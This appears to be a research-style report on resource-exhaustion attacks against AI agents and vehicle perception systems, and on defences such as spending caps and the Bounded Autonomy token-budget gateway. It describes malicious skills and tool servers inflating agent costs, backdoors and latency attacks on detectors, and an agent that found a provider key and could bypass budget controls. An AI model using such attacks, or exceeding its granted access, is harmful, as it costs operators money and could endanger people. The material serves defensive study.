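Even with an up-to-date bill, an operator needs to know what the tokens were for to tell whether someone attacked the system, because legitimate use can cost as much as an attack. Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created OpenClaw, had a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million, or about $43,000 a day, from heavy use of coding agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is more per day than the METR thieves used. Lichtenberg also repeats a report that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps.

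### Who gets money back

Customers who asked for relief had mixed results. AWS reportedly cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71%. Google had not adjusted the Mexican developers' bill by early March, about three weeks after the theft. The forum user tried to discuss the Codex charges with OpenAI, but neither available contact route helped. Jenkins complained that Claude has "no refund button" and no way to dispute a charge.

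The closest precedent for a bill that strangers run up from outside is an older case from ordinary cloud storage. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, describes how an AWS customer, Maciej Pocwierz, created a storage folder and happened to give it a name that a widely used program used by default. Copies of the program sent the folder 100 million requests in one day. AWS refused the requests but still charged him $5 per million. Anyone who knew a folder's name could have increased its owner's bill the same way, without an account or a key. AWS refunded Pocwierz as an exception, and the company's Jeff Barr publicly agreed with the criticism of the policy.

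These individual decisions don't establish what each provider's contract requires, but they suggest that the customer has to pay or dispute the bill first, and that a refund often depends on goodwill. A victim of a malicious tool server would have an even harder case to make, because the provider supplied the computation that the customer's own agent requested, the result was correct, and the tool's supplier could blame poor design.

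### Deliberate waste outside the laboratory

The DN42 case included a deliberate attempt to exhaust an agent, although it is usually described as an accident. Once the volunteers decided the agent was malicious, some of them tried to waste its tokens and its operator's money. According to Lan Tian, they gave it pointless calculations, tried to increase its AWS traffic charges, and directed it to tarpits, websites that produce endless worthless text. The agent kept going until the operator stopped it. The volunteers probably added only a small part of the bill, since most of it reportedly came from repeated deployments.

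Website owners have used tarpits against AI companies since at least January 2025. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a free tarpit that generates page after page of links leading back to itself. It wastes the time and computing power of crawlers, the programs that collect text for training AI models. Its makers and users mostly see it as protection for their own sites, but its pseudonymous developer also suggests using it "offensively". A crawler isn't an agent and may do very little computation per page, so Nepenthes is much cheaper to withstand than an attack on a reasoning model.

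All the confirmed criminal cases here involve stolen keys. None of the bills above came from a planted puzzle, a poisoned skill or a hostile tool server. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims are much more likely to overlook an extra 20 cents than a bill for $82,000.

Mandiant reports that in February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found malicious OpenClaw skills in circulation. The skills looked like useful automation packages but installed programs that steal passwords or let an outsider control the computer. Their makers could have wasted the owners' tokens but instead went after something they could sell.

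## Slowed vehicles and stalled services, the cost in safety

Wasted computation can cause physical harm when it delays a machine that has to act quickly. A car at 50 km/h travels almost seven metres in half a second, so it can recognise a pedestrian correctly but too late. Most research on this danger concerns the cameras of self-driving cars. Researchers have produced long delays in laboratories and crashes in simulators, but none of the studies below reports a crash or an injury on a public road.

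### Why phantom objects slow a detector

An object detector draws a box around each car, person or sign in a picture. It first proposes many candidate boxes, often several for the same object, and drops those with low confidence scores. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

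Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, first tried ordinary sponge examples on YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. They failed, because few of the network's activations are zero in any case. The clean-up step was a better target because its work depends on the number of boxes. If no two boxes overlap, the software has to compare every pair, which for *n* candidates means

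$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. (The paper calls the growth factorial, but it is quadratic.) An ordinary driving picture left about 80 candidates for the clean-up, or at most 3,160 comparisons. With the attack's pattern added, a picture left about 19,200, or up to 184 million. The clean-up time rose only from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, because a graphics card makes many comparisons at once.

An attacker can therefore delay detection without hiding anything. The pattern fills the picture with thousands of tiny phantom objects, but the delayed results may still include the real pedestrian. In practice, longer delays usually mean that the system also loses real objects. On recorded driving video, the attack raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, cutting the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. In tests on still pictures, the same settings preserved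 only 18% of the original detections. Gentler settings preserved 77% and made processing 45% slower. This adds about 11 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 centimetres.

The delay also depends on the hardware. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked a small YOLO model on a Jetson NX, a compact Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds. On an A100 data-centre card, it rose from 16 to 54. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 2.9 metres in the 207 milliseconds added on the Jetson. The attack also made the detector's output nearly useless, with a standard accuracy score close to zero. Both teams had white-box access and changed the image files directly, so neither showed that its attack would work through a camera.

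### From late detections to a collision

A self-driving car's planning software relies on a tracker to determine where objects are heading. The tracker matches the boxes detected in each frame with the objects it is already following. It also keeps each object for a while after it is no longer detected, so false objects can accumulate from frame to frame. An attack called SlowTrack exploits this and, according to Gu and colleagues' survey, raised the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin computer.

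SlowTrack's developers reported that tracking became 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28.4 times slower. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time and the attack slows it by a factor *A*, the whole system slows by a factor of

$$1 + f(A-1)$$

The two figures imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the time. If the system normally needs *T* milliseconds and has *D* milliseconds before the result is late, the attack causes a missed deadline only when

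$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

If tracking takes 6% of a normal processing time of 40 milliseconds, it has to become more than 26 times slower before the system misses a 100-millisecond deadline. SlowTrack exceeded that, but an attack that made tracking ten times slower would have had no effect on safety. On the Jetson, the whole system took about 4.5 times as long as usual, so the factor of 28.4 doesn't carry over to other equipment.

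The developers also tested SlowTrack on a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. The car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. This is among the best evidence that such attacks could hurt people, but delay may not have been the only cause of the crashes. In the Jetson test, a standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so a car under this attack would get information that was wrong as well as late.

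Other sensors have similar weaknesses. SlowLiDAR (2023) slowed six systems that detect objects with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Its tests were digital, and the survey gives no delay in milliseconds. CP-FREEZER (2025) targets cars that share sensor data by radio. A hostile participant sends messages that slow the step that combines the data. The attack worked every time on a real vehicle testbed and pushed the time per frame above three seconds, more than 90 times the normal time. It would affect only cars that rely on data from other vehicles.

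Two further attacks used a projector to put the pattern into the scene. SlowPerception caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated drives. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, describes DetStorm, which increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

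| Attack | Time per frame or stage | Added distance at 50 km/h | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 24.7 to 62.2 ms | 0.5 m | Digitally, on recorded video |
| Overload, Jetson NX | 23 to 230 ms | 2.9 m | Digitally |
| SlowTrack, tracking on Jetson AGX Orin | 3.27 to 139.9 ms | 1.9 m | Digitally, with crashes in a simulator |
| CP-FREEZER | Over 3,000 ms | Over 41 m | On a real vehicle testbed |
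| SlowPerception | 2,500 ms on average | About 35 m | With a projector, and crashes in a simulator |
| DetStorm | Delay of up to 8,100 ms | Up to 113 m | With a projector, timed on the target hardware |

The distances assume that the car keeps its speed until the result arrives. A car that braked when results failed to arrive on time would travel less far. The longest delays for a single car's own cameras required a projector aimed at the scene, which is harder to arrange and easier to spot than a changed file.

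### Whether the attacks work on current systems

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) tested four published attacks on the clean-up step, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, under more realistic conditions on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. It concluded that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. The four attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model a car uses. A pattern prepared on one set of driving pictures also failed on another.

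That claim goes further than the evidence. Gu and colleagues point out that the team didn't time each attack on each platform. It measured how long the clean-up takes for artificial sets of boxes, then calculated that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics card. The 230 milliseconds in *Overload* would exceed the lower of those limits. If the clean-up runs on an ordinary processor, the older YOLOv5 could take up to two seconds, while YOLOv8 would stay below half a second because it passes on fewer boxes. The evidence that attacks don't transfer is stronger.

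Many newer detectors don't need the clean-up because they are trained to propose one box per object. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these on real driving pictures. The detectors' own speed stayed within 1% of normal under attack, but the phantoms still reached the tracker. When each pixel was changed by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, a common limit for changes that people don't notice, detection and tracking together took 9 to 47% longer with ByteTrack, a popular tracker. No frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. The delays became severe only when the changes were four times as large. Detection and tracking then took up to 13.5 times the normal time with another tracker, and every frame was late.

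The attacker in *TrackFlood* knows the model and can alter pictures between the camera and the detector, for instance through a compromised camera driver. Someone with that much access to a car could probably do more damage by simpler means. The danger from delay alone therefore looks small for a recent camera system on good hardware, though it is larger for older models on small computers.

Some experimental driving systems now use a vision-language model, which turns camera images into a written plan. Like any language model, it takes longer to run when it writes more. One team hid a backdoor in such a model, so that certain reflections in the camera image made it write abnormally long responses. Gu and colleagues found no other study of robots or vehicles using such models that measured extra computation. VidDoS, an attack on models that watch video, was tested on three models, but not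 in a vehicle. It made their output more than 205 times as long and their responses take more than 15 times as long. The danger would depend on whether the car waits for the text before it brakes or uses it only to choose a route.

Robots can also stop acting without any extra computation. The FreezeVLA attack targets models that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements. A single altered image made these models ignore later instructions in 76.2% of cases on average. Software that monitors for high computing loads would presumably miss this attack. *Chatter Attack* warns that long outputs could keep robots and vehicles from reacting in time, but its experiments used only text, so this harm remains an inference.

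### Training detectors to resist, and limiting their work

*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents a defence against delay attacks on object detectors, which its developers believe is the first designed for that purpose. They train the detector on attacked images and give special weight to the background. On a Jetson Orin NX, the trained detector processed 43 frames a second under attack, compared with 13 without the defence. This cuts the time between frames from 77 to 23 milliseconds, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 75 centimetres less between frames.

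Training of this kind usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues say that the detector struck a better balance between accuracy and resistance, but they don't report how much accuracy it lost. A comparable defence for a language model that can stop its computation early reduced accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points, which would be a serious loss in a car.

Another approach is to limit how many objects a stage accepts. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the number of boxes that YOLO may report from 300 to 10, and the results shrank from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8. But the software applies this limit after the clean-up, so it doesn't reduce the time spent on comparisons. The limit protects the tracker from receiving too many boxes in any one frame, though phantoms can still accumulate over many frames. It would also discard real objects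 on a busy street.

A defence called TrackShield sets its limits inside the tracker, before matching begins. Against SlowTrack, it reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 6.27 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It added about one millisecond per frame. It didn't restore the tracker's accuracy, so the car would still get wrong information. With a tracker that also compares objects' appearance, the tracking stage still took nearly 11 seconds, because that comparison happens before the limits apply.

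Limits can also do more harm than the attack. In one of the *TrackFlood* tests, the attack made the system 8% slower. A limit of ten objects per frame cut the slowdown to 1% but kept only 42% of the detections in ordinary pictures, which is far worse than a delay of a few milliseconds. With a detector that normally found only about six objects per frame, the same limit kept 95% of them and cut the slowdown from 17% to 10%.

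### When a shared service slows down

Attacks on shared services can harm users whose own requests are not hostile. In the tool-server study, other users' requests ran at about half speed, and *Chatter Attack* reports that a test service on a single local card failed completely in extreme cases. The Fill and Squeeze attack, which strains a server's memory and queue, made users wait 20 to 280 times as long for the first word of a response. These were all controlled tests, and none measured what happened to someone who needed an answer urgently.

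Waiting times can grow much faster than demand. Some cameras and sensors process easy pictures themselves and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. GateDrain, another attack covered by Gu and colleagues, makes pictures look uncertain. It raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, roughly doubling the cloud's workload. In the team's model of a service already close to capacity, the slowest 1% of ordinary users' requests took 2.3 to 12.8 times as long. A strict limit on requests from unknown users cut the worst waits from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during a simulated flood of requests. But it turned away 52.1% of legitimate requests from people who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%.

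The DeepSeek-R1 outage at launch may not have involved an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to ordinary demand in their survey, but their only source is a January 26, 2025 post on Binance Square, a social platform run by a cryptocurrency exchange. The explanation is plausible, but the post is weak evidence, and hostile traffic may have contributed. The cause made little difference during the outage to customers who had built R1 into their own products.

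Whether an outage endangers anyone depends on what people use the service for and whether they have an alternative. Losing a chatbot for an afternoon only inconveniences a student, but a hospital that uses a language model to sort urgent messages could miss an important one. None of the studies here documents such a case.

### Drained batteries

On battery-powered devices, the extra work makes the device shut down sooner. The sponge images described earlier would barely affect battery life, but models that produce text are more vulnerable. NMTSloth, an attack on translation models, changed as little as one character of the input and drained a mobile device's battery more than 30 times as fast as normal inputs did.

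The effect on battery life depends on how much of a device's energy the model uses. In a study of sensor devices, poisoned models used about four times the normal energy, and pruning reduced this to about 1.3 times. If the model normally accounts for half of a sensor's energy use, quadrupling the model's share would raise the total to 2.5 times the normal amount, and a battery meant to last a year would run out in under five months. After pruning, it would last more than ten months, although pruning also lowers the model's accuracy.

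Heavy use can also overheat a phone, which then slows its own processor. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* suggests that newer phones may be more vulnerable than older ones, because their AI chips skip calculations with zeros to save energy. The study also warns that overheated sensors in self-driving cars could threaten lives, but this is a guess, since its experiments measured battery drain on phones.

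### What to do when a check runs out of time

A time limit can leave a system with no result where it would otherwise have had a late one. Shapira and colleagues argue that this may give attackers what they want, because interrupting a car's detector every few frames would also endanger people. In some YOLO software, one slow image can use up the time allowed for a whole batch, and the program then skips the rest. Under AESOP, an attack on systems that chain several models together, a system with limits in place either processed 0.006 inputs a second instead of 0.578 or discarded 96.7% of its data.

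The system could carry on without the missing result. This works for short gaps, since a tracker can predict where each object will be in the next few frames. At 40 frames a second, three missing frames last 75 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about one metre. Carrying on without a result is a bad rule for a security check, because anyone who can slow the check down can get past it. Safety checks built on language models can be overloaded as well, so a designer can't count on them to finish in time.

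Stopping is safer when a wrong action would be hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting files. But a system that stops whenever it is unsure is easy for an attacker to stop. In tests of one such attack on robots, short spoken warnings triggered a protective halt in up to 98.3% of cases, without any extra computation. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a collision and a robot arm may be holding something heavy.

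A person can take over if the decision can wait, as when an agent requests approval to send money. This works only if someone is on duty and doesn't receive so many requests that they approve them without looking. Emergency braking can't wait. If a distracted driver needed ten seconds to take control, a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres first. The vehicle therefore needs an automatic response, such as slowing down as soon as results are late and stopping at the roadside if they don't resume.

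Designers also have to decide what counts as late. Like the cut-off proposed against sponge examples, a limit based on ordinary inputs may reject legitimate ones, such as pictures of a crowded street. Testing would have to cover the whole chain from camera to brakes, since a delay that one stage tolerates can make the next miss its deadline. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack across such a chain.

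## Compute budgets and the Bounded Autonomy design

A limit on computation can contain any of these attacks, whatever caused the extra work, provided the attacker can't change or bypass it. The attacker can still waste computation up to the limit. AI providers already offer several kinds of limit, which differ in what they count and where they take effect.

| Limit | What it counts | Where it applies | At the limit | What it misses |
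|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response cap | Output tokens in one response, including reasoning | Provider | The response breaks off | Input tokens and the number of calls |
| Effort setting | Nothing | The model | There is no fixed limit | Inputs that make the model reason longer |
| Task budget | New tokens across a task | The model | The model should finish but may go on | Text that the model reads again |
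| Turn cap | Model responses in a run | Agent software | The run ends with an error | The length of each response |
| Run or session budget | Dollars in one run | Agent software or platform | The run pauses or ends | Other runs, and outside services |
| Rate limit | Requests and tokens per minute | Provider | Requests fail for a short time | Slow, steady waste |
| Spending alert | Dollars per month | Billing system | A message goes out and work continues | Anything spent after the message |
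| Monthly spending cap | Dollars per month | Billing system | Requests fail until the next month | Spending not yet counted |

### Limits on a response, task or run

An effort setting controls how thoroughly a model works. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as a trade-off between thoroughness and token use. OpenAI says its setting guides how much a model thinks, and customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra. The setting greatly affects ordinary costs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran programming tasks on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the average cost per run rose from 12 cents at low effort to 56 cents at the maximum. But the setting is a weak defence. Under the OverThink attack, OpenAI's o1 at low effort still used 14 times its normal reasoning tokens.

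Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running count of the tokens it has left for a whole task. The budget is advisory, so it depends on the model following it, and the model is the part of the system that an attacker is trying to mislead. The budget also doesn't count text that the agent resends with each call. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 10.4 million input tokens in 100 calls, a task budget would count only about 200,000 of them.

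Developers who build agents on Claude Code with Anthropic's toolkit, the Agent SDK, can set firmer limits on turns and dollars. Anthropic's guide to the SDK says that neither limit applies unless the developer sets it. One turn can include several tool calls, so developers who want to limit those have to add code that rejects calls before they run. If a message is waiting when a run reaches its turn cap, the turn count restarts for that message, but the dollar total carries over. The cost of a response is known only after it arrives, so spending can pass the dollar cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

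For agents it hosts, Anthropic adds up the list price of tokens, web searches and running time, and checks the total before each model request. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a session with a 50-cent budget might stop at 53 cents, because the last request runs to completion. The session then pauses with its history intact and resumes if the customer raises the budget. If a customer sets up an agent that starts many sessions, each session gets its own budget, so 1,000 sessions with 50-cent budgets could spend $500. The total also excludes anything the agent rents elsewhere, such as the servers that made up most of the DN42 bill.

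A budget works only if its counter is reliable. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running other programs, says its agent software keeps budget counters in memory. Restarting the server therefore gives a resumed conversation a fresh allowance.

### Rate limits and spending caps

Rate limits protect a provider's capacity better than a customer's money. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the lowest standard tier can generate 400,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. At the $22 per million tokens that Park and colleagues paid, that output would cost $8.80 a minute and reach the tier's $500 monthly spending cap in under an hour. On the highest standard tier, the rate limit allows $2,640 of output an hour, and the monthly cap is $200,000.

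Cached input doesn't count towards Anthropic's input limits. In the tests of a malicious OpenClaw skill, nearly all the input came from the cache, so such a limit would have counted very little of the attack. OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not individual users, so one visitor to a company's chatbot could use up everyone else's allowance unless the company adds its own limit for each visitor.

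Some spending caps don't stop usage. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let traffic continue, from hard limits, which make requests fail. Customers who enter a monthly amount have to turn on enforcement separately, which might explain how the forum user mentioned earlier exceeded a $600 limit.

Even an enforced cap can take effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any usage during that time. Ten minutes would cost about $290 at the average rate thieves ran up charges on the Mexican developers' key, and more than $8,000 at the accounting agent's rate.

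Caps can also cover less than their owners expect. The cap in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* applies to one service in one project, and it doesn't switch off servers or storage already in use. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. Anthropic's limit on a customer's default workspace may not cover some use of Claude Code and hosted agents, although the limit for the whole organisation covers both.

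A monthly cap can also replace a large bill with a long outage. If an attacker uses up the budget on the third of the month, requests fail until the next month unless the customer raises the cap, which gives the attacker more to spend. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes how a company can cap each developer's spending by the day, week or month. A daily cap for each developer limits the loss and the outage to one person and one day.

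### How Bounded Autonomy divides a task

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sets a budget for each step of a task and refuses any call that might exceed it. A trusted program called the host runs the agent. All model and tool calls pass through a part of the host called the gateway.

Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed plan for the type of task. The plan lists the steps in order, with the tools each step may use and a test for whether it is complete. The agent can decide how to carry out a step but can't add one, so an attacker can't obtain a new budget by persuading the agent that more work is necessary.

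The host applies each completion test itself. After a refund, for example, it looks up the order in the company's database and ignores whatever the agent or a tool reports. The next step can begin only after this check. A malicious tool server therefore no longer controls whether a job counts as finished.

The host also drops a completed step's conversation from the prompt and passes on a short record of the facts that the next step needs. Ordinary software writes the record without a model call. An inflated tool reply therefore stops costing money once its step is over.

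Each step receives one token budget, and retrying, restarting or renaming the step doesn't renew it. The team derives the amount from harmless training runs. For each training task, it finds the step that needed the most tokens. It then chooses a figure that covers 95% of tasks, adjusts it using held-out tasks, and adds 2%. Every step in the same field of work gets this amount, or more if its first call requires more. A short step therefore gets enough tokens for a long one, and an attacker could waste the extra tokens.

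The formula treats an unfinished training task as needing unlimited tokens, so it produces no budget if more than about one task in twenty is unfinished. Agents completed only about half the tasks in Chen and colleagues' banking tests, so the team presumably repeated or selected its training runs. If the team left out the tasks that agents never finished, the budgets may be too small for the hardest tasks.

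### Reserving tokens before each call

Before each model call, the gateway calculates the most that the call could use, which the team calls a quote:

$$q = I + \delta + O_{\max}$$

Here *I* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *δ* is a small margin for counting errors, and *O*<sub>max</sub> is the response cap. The gateway admits the call only if *q* fits within the step's remaining budget. It reserves *q* tokens, makes the call, records the actual use *c*, and returns the unused *q* − *c* to the step. The response cap guarantees that *c* never exceeds *q*, so an admitted call always stays within the step's budget.

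Anthropic's session budget uses a weaker test. It only checks that spending hasn't reached the cap yet, so the last request can push spending over it.

At any moment, each token in the run's total cap *H* is in one of five places:

$$H = S + P + A_{\text{step}} + A_{\text{free}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

*S* is the number of tokens the run has used, and *P* is the number the gateway has set aside for calls in progress. The other three are the balance of the current step, the tokens not yet assigned to a step, and a recovery pool for steps that fail. In the team's tests, the recovery pool held 10% of the cap.

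In the example below, an agent has to find a customer's order and then refund it. All the numbers are invented. The cap is 100,000 tokens, and each step gets 30,000.

| Event | Spent | Set aside | Step | Free | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Step 1 receives its budget | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| The gateway admits a call quoted at 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
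| The call uses 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 23,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| The host confirms step 1 and takes back the rest | 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 83,000 | 10,000 |
| Step 2 receives its budget | 7,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 |
| Two calls use 24,000 | 31,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 |
| A tool returns a huge reply, and the gateway refuses the next call, quoted at 28,000 | 31,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 |
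| The host starts recovery with a call quoted at 7,000 | 31,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 53,000 | 3,000 |
| The recovery call uses 6,000 | 37,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 53,000 | 4,000 |
| The host confirms step 2 and takes back the rest | 37,000 | 0 | 0 | 59,000 | 4,000 |

Each row adds up to 100,000. Before the recovery call, the host builds a new prompt from facts it has verified and leaves out the suspicious reply. It also checks whether the refund has already gone through, so the agent doesn't pay twice. If it can't confirm this either way, it doesn't allow a second attempt.

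All the steps share the recovery pool, and a run can make at most three recovery attempts. If the recovery call in the example had failed, the remaining 4,000 tokens wouldn't have covered another call of the same size, and the run would have ended with 59,000 ordinary tokens unused. Chen and colleagues accept such losses because if a failed step could draw on the ordinary tokens, an attacker could get more of them by causing failures.

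Quoting the maximum also leaves part of each budget unusable. In the team's tests, the response cap was 16,000 tokens for one model and 32,000 for the other, so a step with fewer tokens left than the cap could not make even a short call. Lowering the cap would make some of those tokens usable but might cut off long answers.

The ledger counts all tokens equally, though their prices differ greatly. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, 100,000 tokens cost about 2 cents as cached input and $2.20 as output. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. A token cap high enough to cover all the rereading could therefore allow a very large bill if an attack made the model write more. The same accounting rule would work in dollars if each part of the quote were multiplied by its price.

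### Tests against three attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They used 354 tasks to set the budgets, 88 to choose other settings, and 127 for the final test, covering airlines, shops, telecoms, banking and a small practice set. The models were Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same fixed plan but none of the budgets, completion checks or recovery.

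The first attack repeatedly added long material to the agent's conversation, the second inflated a single tool reply, and the third returned false timeout errors. The table gives Qwen's results at the highest level of each attack.

| Condition | Tokens per task, no defence | Tokens per task, defence | Success, no defence | Success, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
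| Long material added four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against the oversized reply, reducing the amplification factor from 5.1 to about 1.2. The false timeouts had a factor of only 1.2 without the defence, so there was little waste to prevent. DeepSeek's results were similar. The defence reduced its token use from about 720,000 to 186,000 for the oversized reply, by 14% for the added material, and by 8% for the timeouts.

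Limiting token use sometimes meant that the agent failed to finish its task. When the attack added long material four times, Qwen's completion rate was 14 percentage points lower with the defence than without it, a difference of about 18 of the 127 tasks. DeepSeek also completed fewer tasks with the defence at the highest level of every attack. These agents saved tokens partly by stopping before the customer had what they wanted, so the attacker still caused a denial of service.

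Recovery prevented many more failures. The next table averages Qwen's success over all levels of each attack.

| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added material | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized reply | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

On normal tasks, the defence barely changed the overall results. With it, DeepSeek completed 86% of tasks instead of 83% and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Qwen's success rate rose from 90% to 100% on airline tasks and fell from 69% to 64% on shop tasks, but each change amounts to only two tasks.

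Chen and colleagues aim, among other things, to keep false interruptions rare, but they don't report how often they occur. The nearest measure is success on normal tasks, which could miss some of them. If the gateway interrupts a legitimate step and recovery then completes it, the task still counts as a success, even though the customer has waited longer and the run has less recovery budget left for a real attack.

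The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent free to choose its own steps would have completed more or fewer tasks, because both agents had a fixed plan. The team set the size of the attacks in advance, and they were small compared with the malicious tool servers that multiplied output by up to 658. An attacker who knew the budget rule could try to use almost all of every step's allowance without triggering an interruption.

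### Tasks that the design excludes

The guarantee depends on a trustworthy host and gateway, and on accurate token counts. If a provider reports more tokens than the quote, the gateway stops the run, but the money has already been spent. The ledger would not have protected the customer who reported bills for several times more output than the cap allowed, except by stopping the run early. An agent that found a key to a model provider, as the Codex agent with the $453 bill did, could also bypass the gateway.

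Someone also has to write the plan in advance, including a completion test for each step. This suits refunds, bookings and account changes, which follow known procedures and leave a record in a database. It doesn't suit an agent diagnosing an unfamiliar software fault, since nobody knows beforehand how many places it will have to look. Research questions are harder still, because the host has no database entry to confirm that a literature review is complete.

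Software can check the result of some open-ended tasks, such as programming tasks with good tests, even though the steps are unknown. An operator could treat the whole task as a single step, with one budget and one final check. The run would still have a firm cap, but the prompt would keep growing, and the host would have no verified progress to return to after a failure.

An agent can also waste its budget when its tools return accurate results. If a host required confirmation that OverServe's constantly changing staff directory was up to date, it would never mark the step complete, and the agent would use up the step's budget and then whatever it could draw from the recovery pool. The loss would be limited, but the person writing the plan would have to notice that the condition might never hold.

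The token ledger also leaves out what tools cost. The gateway separately limits the number and duration of tool calls (the tests allowed 400 calls and 35 minutes per run), but an agent can use one short call to rent a server that keeps running for a month. An agent with access to a cloud account also needs a limit on what it can rent.

### Choosing a cap

A token cap that is too low stops legitimate work, while one that is too high lets an attack use many tokens before it is stopped. To set a reasonable cap, an operator needs to know how much token use varies without an attack.

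In Smékal's 2,700 runs, the cost of repeating a task with the same instructions and effort typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two-thirds of repeats cost between the usual amount divided by 1.34 and the usual amount multiplied by 1.34. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs is expected to cost about 1.8 times as much as the least expensive, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found.

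The table shows how many legitimate runs a cap would stop if compute use followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve. The spread of 2 is an invented figure for an operator who sets one cap for mixed tasks.

| Cap, as a multiple of the median cost | Runs stopped, spread of 1.34 | Runs stopped, spread of 2 | Most an attack can add to a median run |
|---|---|---|---|
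| 1.5 | 8% | 28% | 0.5 times the median |
| 2 | 0.9% | 16% | 1 times |
| 3 | 0.01% | 6% | 2 times |
| 5 | Almost none | 1% | 4 times |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.04% | 9 times |

The real share of stopped runs is probably higher at the looser caps, because a spread of 1.34 would practically never produce the 30-fold differences in Bai and colleagues' most extreme cases.

A cap of twice the usual cost is therefore reasonable for a familiar, repeated task. With a mixture of tasks, it would stop about one in six legitimate runs. Token use can vary widely between tasks. Among the 500 software problems that Bai and colleagues used, the problem that needed the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that needed the fewest.

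Accurate estimates of each task's token use would allow tighter caps, but neither people nor models estimate it well. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The models' own estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were usually too low, so a cap based on them would stop many legitimate runs.

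A trial run works better. Smékal ran a new task once at low effort, for about 11 cents, and used the result to predict the task's average cost with other instructions and effort settings. The typical error was 36%, and multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered 90% of the settings. Ten trial runs reduced the multiplier only to 1.7. A hard cap on a single run needs a larger multiplier, because individual runs vary around the average. The method also relied on data from four similar programming tasks, so it may work less well for an unusual task.

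Anthropic recommends starting its task budgets at the 99th percentile of measured use, the level that 99% of tasks stay below. If used as a hard cap, that level would stop one task in a hundred. Estimating it also takes a lot of data. An operator who sets the cap at the highest use among 100 measured tasks has a 37% chance of setting it below the true 99th percentile, and needs about 300 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%.

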